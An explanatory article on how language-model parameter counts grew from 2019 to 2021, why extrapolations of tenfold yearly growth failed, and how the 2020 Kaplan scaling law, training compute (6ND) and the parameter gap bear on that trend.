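# Parameter-count extrapolations of language models and their break after compute-optimal scaling

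## What a parameter count measures

A parameter is a number inside a neural network that training adjusts. The parameter count of a language model, written N, is how many of these numbers it has. It measures one input to the model, not how well the model performs. For some years, parameter count was the usual measure of a model's size. From 2019 to 2021, the largest language models grew roughly tenfold a year by this measure, and many people extrapolated the trend to models of 10 or 100 trillion parameters. The trend broke after 2022, when new research changed how developers divided a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text.

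### Parameters, tokens and loss

Almost all large language models are Transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A Transformer is a stack of similar layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by large tables of parameters (matrices) and adds up the results. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

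The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The collection of web pages used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, and a passage processed twice counts twice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, processed 300 billion tokens. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but got less than halfway through a much larger filtered crawl of the web.

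Loss is the average error of a model's predictions, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one in ten, the loss is about 2.3. At a probability of one in two, it is about 0.7.

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of its parameters are therefore unused for any given token, so it has two parameter counts, total and active.

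Anyone who knows a model's architecture can calculate its parameter count, N. In the standard Transformer, each layer has a width d, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. Each layer has four d × d attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and two d × 4d feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Together they hold 12d² parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, so its layers hold 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.95 billion, parameters. The embeddings, tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, add 0.64 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion, which OpenAI rounded to 175 billion.

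Conventions differ on whether to count embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of N because their fits were cleaner without them, whereas Brown and colleagues counted every trainable parameter. Embeddings make up less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters, but nearly a third of the 125 million parameters in the smallest model of the GPT-3 family.

### From parameters to training compute

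Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, a short calculation gives C from N and D.

To predict a token, a language model makes a forward pass through its layers. It multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. With two operations per parameter, a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

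Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook on running large models, derives the cost matrix by matrix. Every matrix requires two calculations on the way back. One gives the effect of its own parameters on the loss, which the training algorithm needs in order to adjust them. The other gives the effect of the matrix's inputs on the loss, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Each of the two costs as much as the forward step did, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. Over D tokens, the total is

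C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND.

The formula is an approximation, and its errors are well understood. It assumes that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. In Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla found that the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer lowers the ratio because it has no layer before it and can skip the second calculation. Small training batches raise it because the parameter update then takes a noticeable share of the computation. For deep networks and large batches, which are normal for language models, the ratio is close to 2:1.

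The formula also ignores the operations that attention uses to compare tokens. These involve no parameters, and their number depends on how much text the model processes at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' accounting, they add about 1.4% to the forward pass of GPT-3, which handled 2,048 tokens at a time. The omission matters for much longer texts. According to How To Scale Your Model, these operations outweigh the rest once the number of tokens exceeds about eight times the model's width, or some 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000.

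Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates text and learns from how well that text scores, needs its own compute estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N operations per generated token: 2N to write the token, 2N for a separate reference model to compute how probable it finds that token, and 6N to learn from it. Some set-ups omit the reference model, which reduces the total to 8N. The paper still uses 6ND for the main training run of dense models.

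For GPT-3, the calculation is

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about ten years to perform that many.

Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, so generating each token takes about 2N operations, or 350 billion for GPT-3. Training takes 6ND operations, so a model has to generate about 3D tokens before running it has used as much computation as training it. For GPT-3 that is 900 billion tokens. The computation per generated token does not depend on D, so training a model on ten times as much text does not increase the computation needed to run it if the number of parameters stays the same.

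For a mixture-of-experts model, N in these formulas has to be the active parameter count. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The active count gives a training compute of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total count would give about thirty times as much.

### One factor of two

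Because C is proportional to the product of N and D, growth multiplies in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in parameters × growth in tokens.

Suppose the compute for the largest training run rises a hundredfold. Developers can use the increase to train a model a hundred times larger, to train on a hundred times more text, or to make both ten times larger. The parameter trend differs in the three cases, although compute grows equally. Someone who plots only parameters has to assume how much the training text grew.

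The assumption was harmless within the GPT-3 family because OpenAI trained all eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. Parameters and compute therefore both rise about 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Parameters and compute are only loosely linked across families. The table below combines calculations by Brown and colleagues with figures compiled in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). RoBERTa-Large is a Facebook model from 2019, LaMDA is a Google dialogue model, and Gopher is a DeepMind model.

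| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.355 billion | 2,000 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| LaMDA 137B | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher 280B | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

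The second model has more than seven times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large but took about the same compute. LaMDA is smaller than the full GPT-3 but took three quarters more compute. It matched Gopher with half the parameters.

A parameter trend could still stand in for a compute trend if developers chose D by a consistent rule. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, concede that size and training cost are not proportional in general, but add that scaling laws had since 2020 led researchers to a nearly fixed ratio of model size to dataset size. The models in the table fit this poorly, since LaMDA had about 4.9 tokens per parameter and Gopher about 1.2. A compute forecast based on parameter counts also depends heavily on the rule. A model ten times larger needs ten times the compute if the number of tokens stays fixed, but a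 hundred times if the ratio stays fixed, because the tokens grow tenfold too.

### Why forecasters used the count

Much of the parameter count's appeal was that it was easy to obtain. Developers usually published it, and when they didn't, others could calculate it from a description of the model's layers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to filling gaps in its database, calculates 210 million parameters for the original 2017 Transformer, close to the 213 million its developers reported.

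Training compute was harder to estimate than parameter count. For a 2020 image model, OpenAI disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on one type of chip. To arrive at an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, Epoch AI had to assume which number format the chips used and that they ran at 30% of their peak speed. In *parameter count of ml systems through time*, an early appeal for data, Sevilla called parameter count "hardly the most important metric" but particularly easy to estimate.

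A statistical model from the 1950s has adjustable numbers just as a Transformer does, so their parameter counts can go on one chart. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave forecasters a technical reason to take that chart seriously. They found that a Transformer's loss depended strongly on N and very little on its shape. With N held fixed, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If shape matters this little, N alone can describe an architecture fairly well.

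Parameter counts also invited comparison with the brain. The strength of a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, changes with learning, much as a parameter's value does. *Computational Foundations*, an online course text, puts the human total at approximately 100 trillion synapses, and some forecasts used that number as a target for parameter counts. The comparison has little support, since, as the same text notes, nobody knows how comparable a synapse is to a parameter.

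### The 2021 dataset

Before 2021, parameter counts were scattered across individual papers and a few small tables. That year Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón released what was, as far as they knew, the largest public dataset of them. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* describes the dataset, which covers 139 machine learning systems from 1952 to 2021, most of them neural networks for vision, language or games. The researchers chose systems they judged notable, considering citations (more than 1,000), awards and historical importance. When a paper presented several sizes of a model, they generally recorded the main one or the largest.

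The coverage is very uneven. Only 25 of the 139 systems date from before 2000, or about one every two years over half a century. The authors also list biases towards papers in English, systems that they personally found interesting, and academic publications, because companies disclosed less about commercial systems. They expected to have made mistakes in reading hundreds of papers, and offered readers $5 for each one found.

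The chart's data have an acknowledged bias towards papers that stated the parameter count plainly, particularly those on larger models whose developers wanted to test how large a model could get. Because the data also tend to include the largest version of each model, the recent part of the chart leans towards the largest models that developers built. An extrapolation from that part is therefore a poor guide to the typical model and is sensitive to a few projects whose main goal was size.

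The authors also doubted that parameter counts were comparable across fields or even across architectures. Mixture-of-experts models, their example, can have very many parameters but use little compute per parameter. An extreme case is the largest system in the dataset, a Facebook recommender system with 12 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as GPT-3. Such systems keep most of their parameters in embedding tables, from which the computer looks up only a few rows. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts an embedding lookup as zero arithmetic operations.

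Sevilla and his co-authors said their findings had only weak support, including a jump in the growth of language models sometime between 2016 and 2018. They considered training compute and dataset size arguably more important than model size, and wanted to add fields for both. Epoch AI has since built a database that records all three. It tracked over 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, with a confidence grade for each model's figures. The best grade means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, and the worst means it is probably within a factor of about 31.

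## How fast language models grew from 2019 to 2021

Eight dense language models trace the growth that forecasters extrapolated. The table lists them by the month in which their developers announced them.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | not published | – |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 19 |
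| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | over 1,000 billion | over 90 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 157 billion | 9 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |

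Early token counts have to be worked out from other published figures. For GPT-2, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives only the size of the training text, 40 gigabytes. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) reports 300,000 training steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 157 billion tokens in total. According to its *Turing-NLG* announcement, Microsoft trained its own model for the same number of steps, with the same number of tokens in each.

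T5 fits the series least well. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that Google trained it on more than 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on less than a third as many. T5's architecture also has two parts, and each token passes through only half of the parameters. GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters as T5, but Brown and colleagues calculate that training it took only about 9.5 times as much compute.

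From GPT-3 on, the number of training tokens hardly changed. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) reports that AI21 Labs closely followed GPT-3's training settings and used the same number of tokens, 300 billion. The model's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, compared with GPT-3's 50,000, so its tokens are longer and the same number covers roughly 39% more English text. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model three times the size of GPT-3 on 270 billion tokens.

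Developers had more text than they used. DeepMind collected 2.35 trillion tokens for Gopher and trained on 12.8% of them, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) traces the common practice of training on about 300 billion tokens to GPT-3's set-up and to a 2020 scaling law that favored larger models over more data.

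Published token counts do not always agree. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the source of some of the counts in the previous section, lists 325 billion tokens for Gopher, but the team that trained it reports 300 billion. The gap is much larger for LaMDA. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion tokens, a quarter of the 674 billion in *Emergent Abilities*. How LaMDA's training compute compares with that of Gopher and GPT-3 therefore depends on which count is right.

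### The choice of endpoints

Megatron-Turing NLG has 353 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was announced 32 months later. The yearly growth factor is therefore 353 raised to the power 12/32, or about 9. The claim that models grew roughly tenfold a year comes from this calculation. Other pairs of models from the same table give very different rates.

| From | To | Growth in parameters | Time | Growth per year |
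|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Turing-NLG | 11-fold | 12 months | 11-fold |
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 117-fold | 15.5 months | 40-fold |
| GPT-2 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 353-fold | 32 months | 9-fold |
| Turing-NLG | Megatron-Turing NLG | 31-fold | 20 months | 8-fold |
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 3-fold | 16.5 months | 2.2-fold |

A line fitted to the parameter counts of all eight models on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal growth factors, rises about sixfold a year. On that scale, four-fifths of the increase from GPT-2 to Megatron-Turing NLG had occurred by May 2020, less than halfway through the period. The tenfold increase from Turing-NLG to GPT-3, which took a little over three months, accounts for two-fifths of the total.

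Growth had therefore slowed well before 2022, and late publication does not explain the slowdown. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, but Rae and colleagues' documentation dates the model to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. Gopher was 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, so growth over those months was again about 2.2-fold a year.

An extrapolation depends heavily on the growth rate chosen. Starting from 530 billion parameters in October 2021, model size would reach 10 trillion in early 2023 and 100 trillion in early 2024 if it grew ninefold a year. If it grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach those sizes in mid-2025 and 2028.

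Some observers noticed the change at the time. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post on the release of Jurassic-1, pointed out that earlier trends implied a successor to GPT-3 with at least ten times as many parameters, but Jurassic-1 had only 2% more. The post suggested that companies might not find it economically viable to build models much larger than GPT-3.

The tenfold rate nevertheless remained the usual description. *Large Language Models*, an essay published by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, repeated it in October 2021, a few days after the announcement of Megatron-Turing NLG. "This is starting to look like another Moore's Law," the author wrote, referring to the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The author warned that "exponentials tend not to end well" and expected diminishing returns, higher costs, more complexity and new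 risks.

By then, the largest dense model had grown only threefold in 16 months, so the essay was describing a growth rate that had already ended. Its main evidence on cost was the author's estimate that anyone repeating the project would have to spend close to $100 million, mostly on servers at $199,000 each. But that money buys a computing cluster that can train many models. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, measured 44.4 seconds per training step on 420 such servers. At that speed, training on 270 billion tokens would take about five weeks.

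### Splitting a model across chips

Until 2019, memory kept most models small. Training requires far more memory than the parameters alone, and Smith and colleagues put the total at 20 bytes per parameter. The parameter takes 2 bytes, and so does its gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust it. More precise copies of both take another 8 bytes, and two running averages that the algorithm maintains take the last 8. A model with 1.3 billion parameters therefore needs 26 gigabytes before it processes any text. Microsoft gave 1.3 billion parameters as the most that would fit on one graphics processor (GPU), even one with 32 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-2 was just over that limit. Megatron-Turing NLG requires more than 10 terabytes, over 130 times the memory of one of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Nvidia and Microsoft used.

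Data parallelism, the usual way to train on many chips, does not solve this problem because each chip works on different text but holds a complete copy of the model. Developers needed ways to split the model itself across chips.

Shoeybi and colleagues split the matrices inside each layer across GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. In the feed-forward part of a layer, each GPU holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so it can do both multiplications without waiting for the others. The GPUs then add up their partial results in a single exchange. They split attention in a similar way, so a layer requires two exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With each copy of the 8.3-billion-parameter model spread over eight GPUs, and 64 copies running side by side, the system kept 76% of a single GPU's efficiency.

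These exchanges are so frequent that they work best within one server, where the links between GPUs are fastest. To spread a model over several servers, developers also used pipeline parallelism, which places successive groups of layers on different servers and passes small batches of text through them in order. Some servers are idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With m batches and p groups of layers, the servers are busy for m/(m + p − 1) of the time, or about 90% when there are eight times as many batches as groups. For Megatron-Turing NLG, Smith and colleagues split each layer across 8 GPUs and divided the 105 layers into 35 groups, so one copy of the model filled 280 GPUs.

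Memory partitioning reduced the waste in data parallelism. Microsoft's version, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO), divides among the chips data that each would otherwise store in full. With ZeRO, Microsoft could spread each copy of Turing-NLG over 4 GPUs instead of 16 and train with 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 that tensor parallelism alone would have required. DeepMind also partitioned memory for Gopher, because the model's parameters and running averages took up about 160 times as much memory as was available on one core of the Google-designed chips it used.

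Part of the growth in 2019 and 2020 was probably a one-time gain from this engineering. Once a model no longer had to fit on one chip, developers could quickly move to the size their existing clusters allowed. Further growth required larger clusters or longer runs. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably require bigger supercomputers, links between several of them, or memory outside the GPUs. They compared the 3,072 GPUs on which a trillion-parameter dense model could train with the 27,648 in Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer.

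### The parameter gap

The same paper, from July 2022, has the most careful statistical analysis of the trend. Villalobos and colleagues extended the 2021 dataset to 238 notable systems and fitted exponential trends to different parts of it. The table gives their slopes as yearly growth factors.

| Systems | Number | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 1.3-fold | 40 months |
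| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 8-fold | 4 months |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 3-fold | 8 months |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no clear trend | – |

The eightfold rate is weak evidence for tenfold growth in language models because it covers notable systems of every kind, including those for vision and games, and release date explains only 31% of the variation in size. The researchers thought two separate trends might describe the period better, because many systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters, many had more than 70 billion, and very few were in between. They called this scarcity the parameter gap.

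Models above the gap show no clear growth in size. Villalobos and colleagues' online summary gives a slope of −0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which the paper rounds to zero. Both give an interval from −0.4 to 0.2, or from a 60% yearly decline to 58% yearly growth, which is still far below tenfold.

The flat slope needs some caution because the group has only 27 members, and the researchers warned that dividing the data by both date and size risked overfitting. Selecting systems by size also pulls the slope towards zero, since every member must exceed 70 billion parameters whatever its date. Still, the result agrees with the table of dense models, in which sizes rose only slowly after GPT-3.

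To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets in which sizes followed one exponential trend with random scatter. A gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000. But most of the systems in that test were not language models, and the gap appears mainly among language models. For the 71 language models alone, the probability was 2%, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence. The dataset also left out some models that fell in the gap, namely a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that did not meet its criteria and smaller versions of some larger models.

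The researchers favored two explanations. One is the work needed to split a model across servers. Developers could train models of up to about 20 billion parameters on the GPUs of a single server. Beyond that, they had to rewrite their software to coordinate several servers, a fixed amount of work that brought little benefit if the model grew only to 40 billion. The threshold is real, but the practitioners who corresponded with the researchers did not name it as a major factor in their decisions about size.

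Under the other explanation, which Villalobos and his co-authors considered better supported, GPT-3's tenfold lead in size over earlier dense language models meant that anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text had to build something at least as large or find a better method, while everyone else worked on cheaper models for other purposes. Most of the models above the gap had indeed set records in generating English or Chinese text. But other large jumps should then have left gaps as well, and Word2vec, a 2013 system for representing words as lists of numbers, left none even though it was also about ten times larger than its predecessors. The researchers were not confident that either explanation, or both together, accounted for the whole effect.

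If competition with GPT-3 did create the upper cluster, it also helps explain why model sizes in that cluster stayed flat. Competitors had a reason to build the cheapest model that could beat GPT-3, and in 2021 that model did not have to be ten times larger.

### Sparse models as outliers

Several mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, had far more total parameters than the dense models of the period. Google's GShard, a translation model from June 2020, had 600 billion. Google's Switch Transformer followed in January 2021. Its developers counted 1.6 trillion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues list 1.7 trillion. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion, in June 2021. Alibaba presented M6-10T, with 10 trillion, in October 2021.

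Adding these four to the eight dense models raises the fitted growth rate from about sixfold to almost tenfold a year. The effect is larger later in the period. The largest parameter count grew 2.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, but 19-fold a year from GPT-3 to M6-10T. A chart that mixes the two kinds of model therefore hides the slowdown after May 2020.

Sparse models can also lower the slope of a trend. Villalobos and colleagues found that language models above the parameter gap appeared to decline in size over time, but the trend became flat when they removed GShard and the Switch Transformer. Both are very large and appeared early, so they raise the beginning of the line. M6-10T appeared late and would raise the end, but it lies outside their fits, which stop at about 2 trillion parameters.

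Developers of dense models distinguished them from sparse models. Smith and colleagues called Megatron-Turing NLG the largest "monolithic" language model and doubted that sparse models used their parameters as effectively. *New GPT-3 competitor* stated that the sparse models with more parameters than GPT-3 had taken much less compute to train and were less powerful.

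## The 2020 scaling law that favored larger models

Developers who enlarged their models but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens had a published reason. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a language model's loss from its number of parameters, amount of training text or training compute. From these fits they derived a rule that most of any increase in compute should go into parameters rather than tokens.

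### Three fitted laws

The researchers trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run consisted of 250,000 parameter updates, called steps, each using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That comes to 131 billion tokens, or five to six passes through the collection.

Kaplan and colleagues measured how parameters, text and compute each affected the loss, while keeping the other two from limiting the result. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the whole collection until the loss had almost stopped falling. For text, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller parts of the collection, and ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped improving. For compute, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each budget.

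| Quantity | Fitted law for the loss L | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Training text | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute | L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP / C)^0.050 | 11% |

All three are power laws, so multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. In the law for text, D counts only distinct tokens, because a model could train on the same text several times.

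The law for the amount of training text rests on the narrowest range of data, a thousandfold span from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, while the parameter counts span a factor of about two million. The researchers had no solid theory for any of the laws and acknowledged that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

### Dividing a compute budget

The laws in the table describe one quantity at a time, but a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against training time. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with two terms, where S is the number of steps:

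L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76.

The first term depends on the model's size and the second on how long it trains. Ten times as many steps cut the second term by 83%, but ten times as many parameters cut the first by only 16%. Longer training therefore soon barely lowers the loss, and further improvement requires a larger model. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first. To keep that proportion, a model ten times larger needs only about 25% more steps.

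This result went against normal practice. Researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling, which Kaplan and colleagues took to mean within 2% of its final value. They calculated that a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if training stopped while its loss was still 10% above its own final value.

As budgets grow, most of the additional text goes into larger batches, meaning more tokens per step, and very little into additional steps. The measured rule was

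N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

The exponents add up to 1, as they must if C is proportional to N × D. With ten times the compute, the best model has 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times as many parameters and trains on 10^0.27, or about 1.9, times as many tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the factors are 29 and 3.5. Doubling the training text under this rule requires 13 times the compute. Tokens per parameter fall by almost two-thirds with every tenfold increase in compute.

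The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the analysis for images, video and mathematical problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. The exponent for model size was close to 0.7 in every case, which surprised them and made the rule look general. They cautioned that they had not yet trained any models for which the rule implied far fewer tokens than parameters.

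### What developers built

The scaling law cannot explain the growth of 2019, which came before it, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG only weeks after the paper appeared.

GPT-3 is the clearest example of a model that followed the law. All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. In the latter, Brown and colleagues explain that they used the earlier analysis as the basis for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. By the 6ND formula, GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute as Turing-NLG. For that increase, the rule gives 8.8 times the parameters and 2.2 times the tokens. The actual factors were 10 and 1.9.

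Henighan and colleagues describe the work on GPT-3 as partly motivated by scaling laws. Brown and colleagues also noted that each earlier increase in model size had improved results, and they wanted to find out whether larger models would be better at learning a task from a few examples in their input. GPT-3 then made the law more credible, because the loss stayed close to the predicted curve over another hundredfold increase in compute.

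Direct evidence comes from two other groups. *Switch Transformers* (2021), from Google, cites the advice to train large models on relatively little data. "Heeding these results," the researchers looked for a way to add parameters without adding computation per example, which led them to a sparse model. BigScience, an open research collaboration, made its own fit of the same kind to plan its multilingual model BLOOM. For a budget 23% larger than GPT-3's, the fit gave 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The team treated that size as an upper limit and settled on 176 billion parameters because it wanted at least 300 billion tokens, so that the less common languages would have enough text.

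The law's influence on the remaining large models is an inference. AI21 Labs copied GPT-3's training settings for Jurassic-1, so the law may have influenced that model only through GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the models' common token count to the law and to GPT-3. They were well placed to judge this for Gopher, their own company's model, but less so for Megatron-Turing NLG. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the law, that increase would have meant 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens, but Microsoft and Nvidia tripled the parameters and used 10% fewer tokens.

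Even so, the largest dense models were smaller than the rule's optimum. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives between 310 and 520 billion parameters, depending on the batch size. For Megatron-Turing NLG, the range is 650 billion to 1.1 trillion. Developers had little reason to aim for the exact optimum, since Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20% more compute. They also noted that a smaller model is cheaper to run.

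### The compute that tenfold growth required

The rule can be used to check the claim that models would continue to grow tenfold a year. Increasing parameters tenfold requires increasing compute by a factor of 10^(1/0.73), or about 23. This is the product of a factor of 10 for the added parameters and a factor of about 2.3 for more training tokens.

Compute has never grown that fast for long. Epoch AI analyzed models released up to May 2024 and concluded that training compute was growing 4- to 5-fold a year. The table applies the rule to several of the rates Epoch measured. Frontier models are those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release.

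| Models | Yearly growth in compute | Parameters under the rule | Tokens under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the tenfold trend | 23-fold | 10-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Notable language models, 2017 to 2024 | 9.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Ten largest language models, mid-2020 to 2024 | 5-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
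| Frontier models, 2018 to 2024 | 4.2-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.5-fold |

The measured rates depend on the choice of models and dates. The 5-fold rate for the largest language models, for example, has a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3, and Epoch AI could date the slowdown that preceded it only to between April 2019 and December 2021. But no row in the table is close to 23. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 5-fold yearly growth for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

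Forecasters could have made much the same calculation in mid-2020. The models released by then show 6.9-fold growth in training compute at the frontier, which implies about fourfold growth in parameters under the rule.

Language models had grown faster before 2020 because they started from a low base. Epoch AI found that the largest ones caught up with the most compute-intensive AI systems of any kind around the time of GPT-3, then slowed to the same pace as the others. GPT-3 used 20 times as much compute as Turing-NLG, and the tenfold trend would have required a similar increase every year. Such an increase was possible once because OpenAI was willing to use as much compute on a language model as anyone had used on any AI system.

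Repeating that leap every year would soon have become unaffordable. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, compute growth since 2018 has probably come mainly from putting more chips in each training cluster, and developers have to buy or rent those chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, increasing compute 23-fold a year would have meant increasing spending 16-fold a year. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the largest training run would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

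Tenfold growth in parameters could have continued only if developers had trained each new model on less text than the one before. Even if they had departed from the rule and kept the number of tokens fixed, tenfold growth in parameters would have needed tenfold growth in compute, about twice the measured rate.

The popular extrapolation of tenfold yearly growth was too fast even under the 2020 scaling law. Starting from GPT-3, it leads to 10 trillion parameters in early 2022 and 100 trillion in early 2023. If compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, the scaling law gives 10 trillion between late 2023 and mid-2024, and 100 trillion between late 2025 and autumn 2026.

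### The crossing near a trillion parameters

The later dates also assume that the law would still hold at those sizes, but Kaplan and colleagues had shown that it could not by comparing two of their own fits. Under the compute law, the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.050 when developers divide their compute budget C optimally. But this division increases the training text only in proportion to C^0.27, and under the law for text, the loss then falls more slowly, in proportion to about C^−0.026.

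According to *the scaling inconsistency*, an online commentary on the problem, the law for text gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with a given amount of text. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, this law and the compute law are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the available text allows, so at least one of the fits must have failed by then.

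Kaplan and colleagues placed the crossing at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a loss of about 1.7. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because a small change in an exponent moves the crossing a long way. The crossing also depends on the coefficients. For a run of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the paper gives the best number of tokens as 20 billion in one place and 40 billion in another. Using the higher number instead of the lower one moves the crossing from about 1.2 trillion parameters to about 6 trillion and makes the compute at that point ten times greater.

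The researchers thought the simplest interpretation was that the laws break down at or before the crossing. They also speculated that the crossing marks the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in its text. In that case, the loss of 1.7 would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language inherently is, and larger models would bring no further gain.

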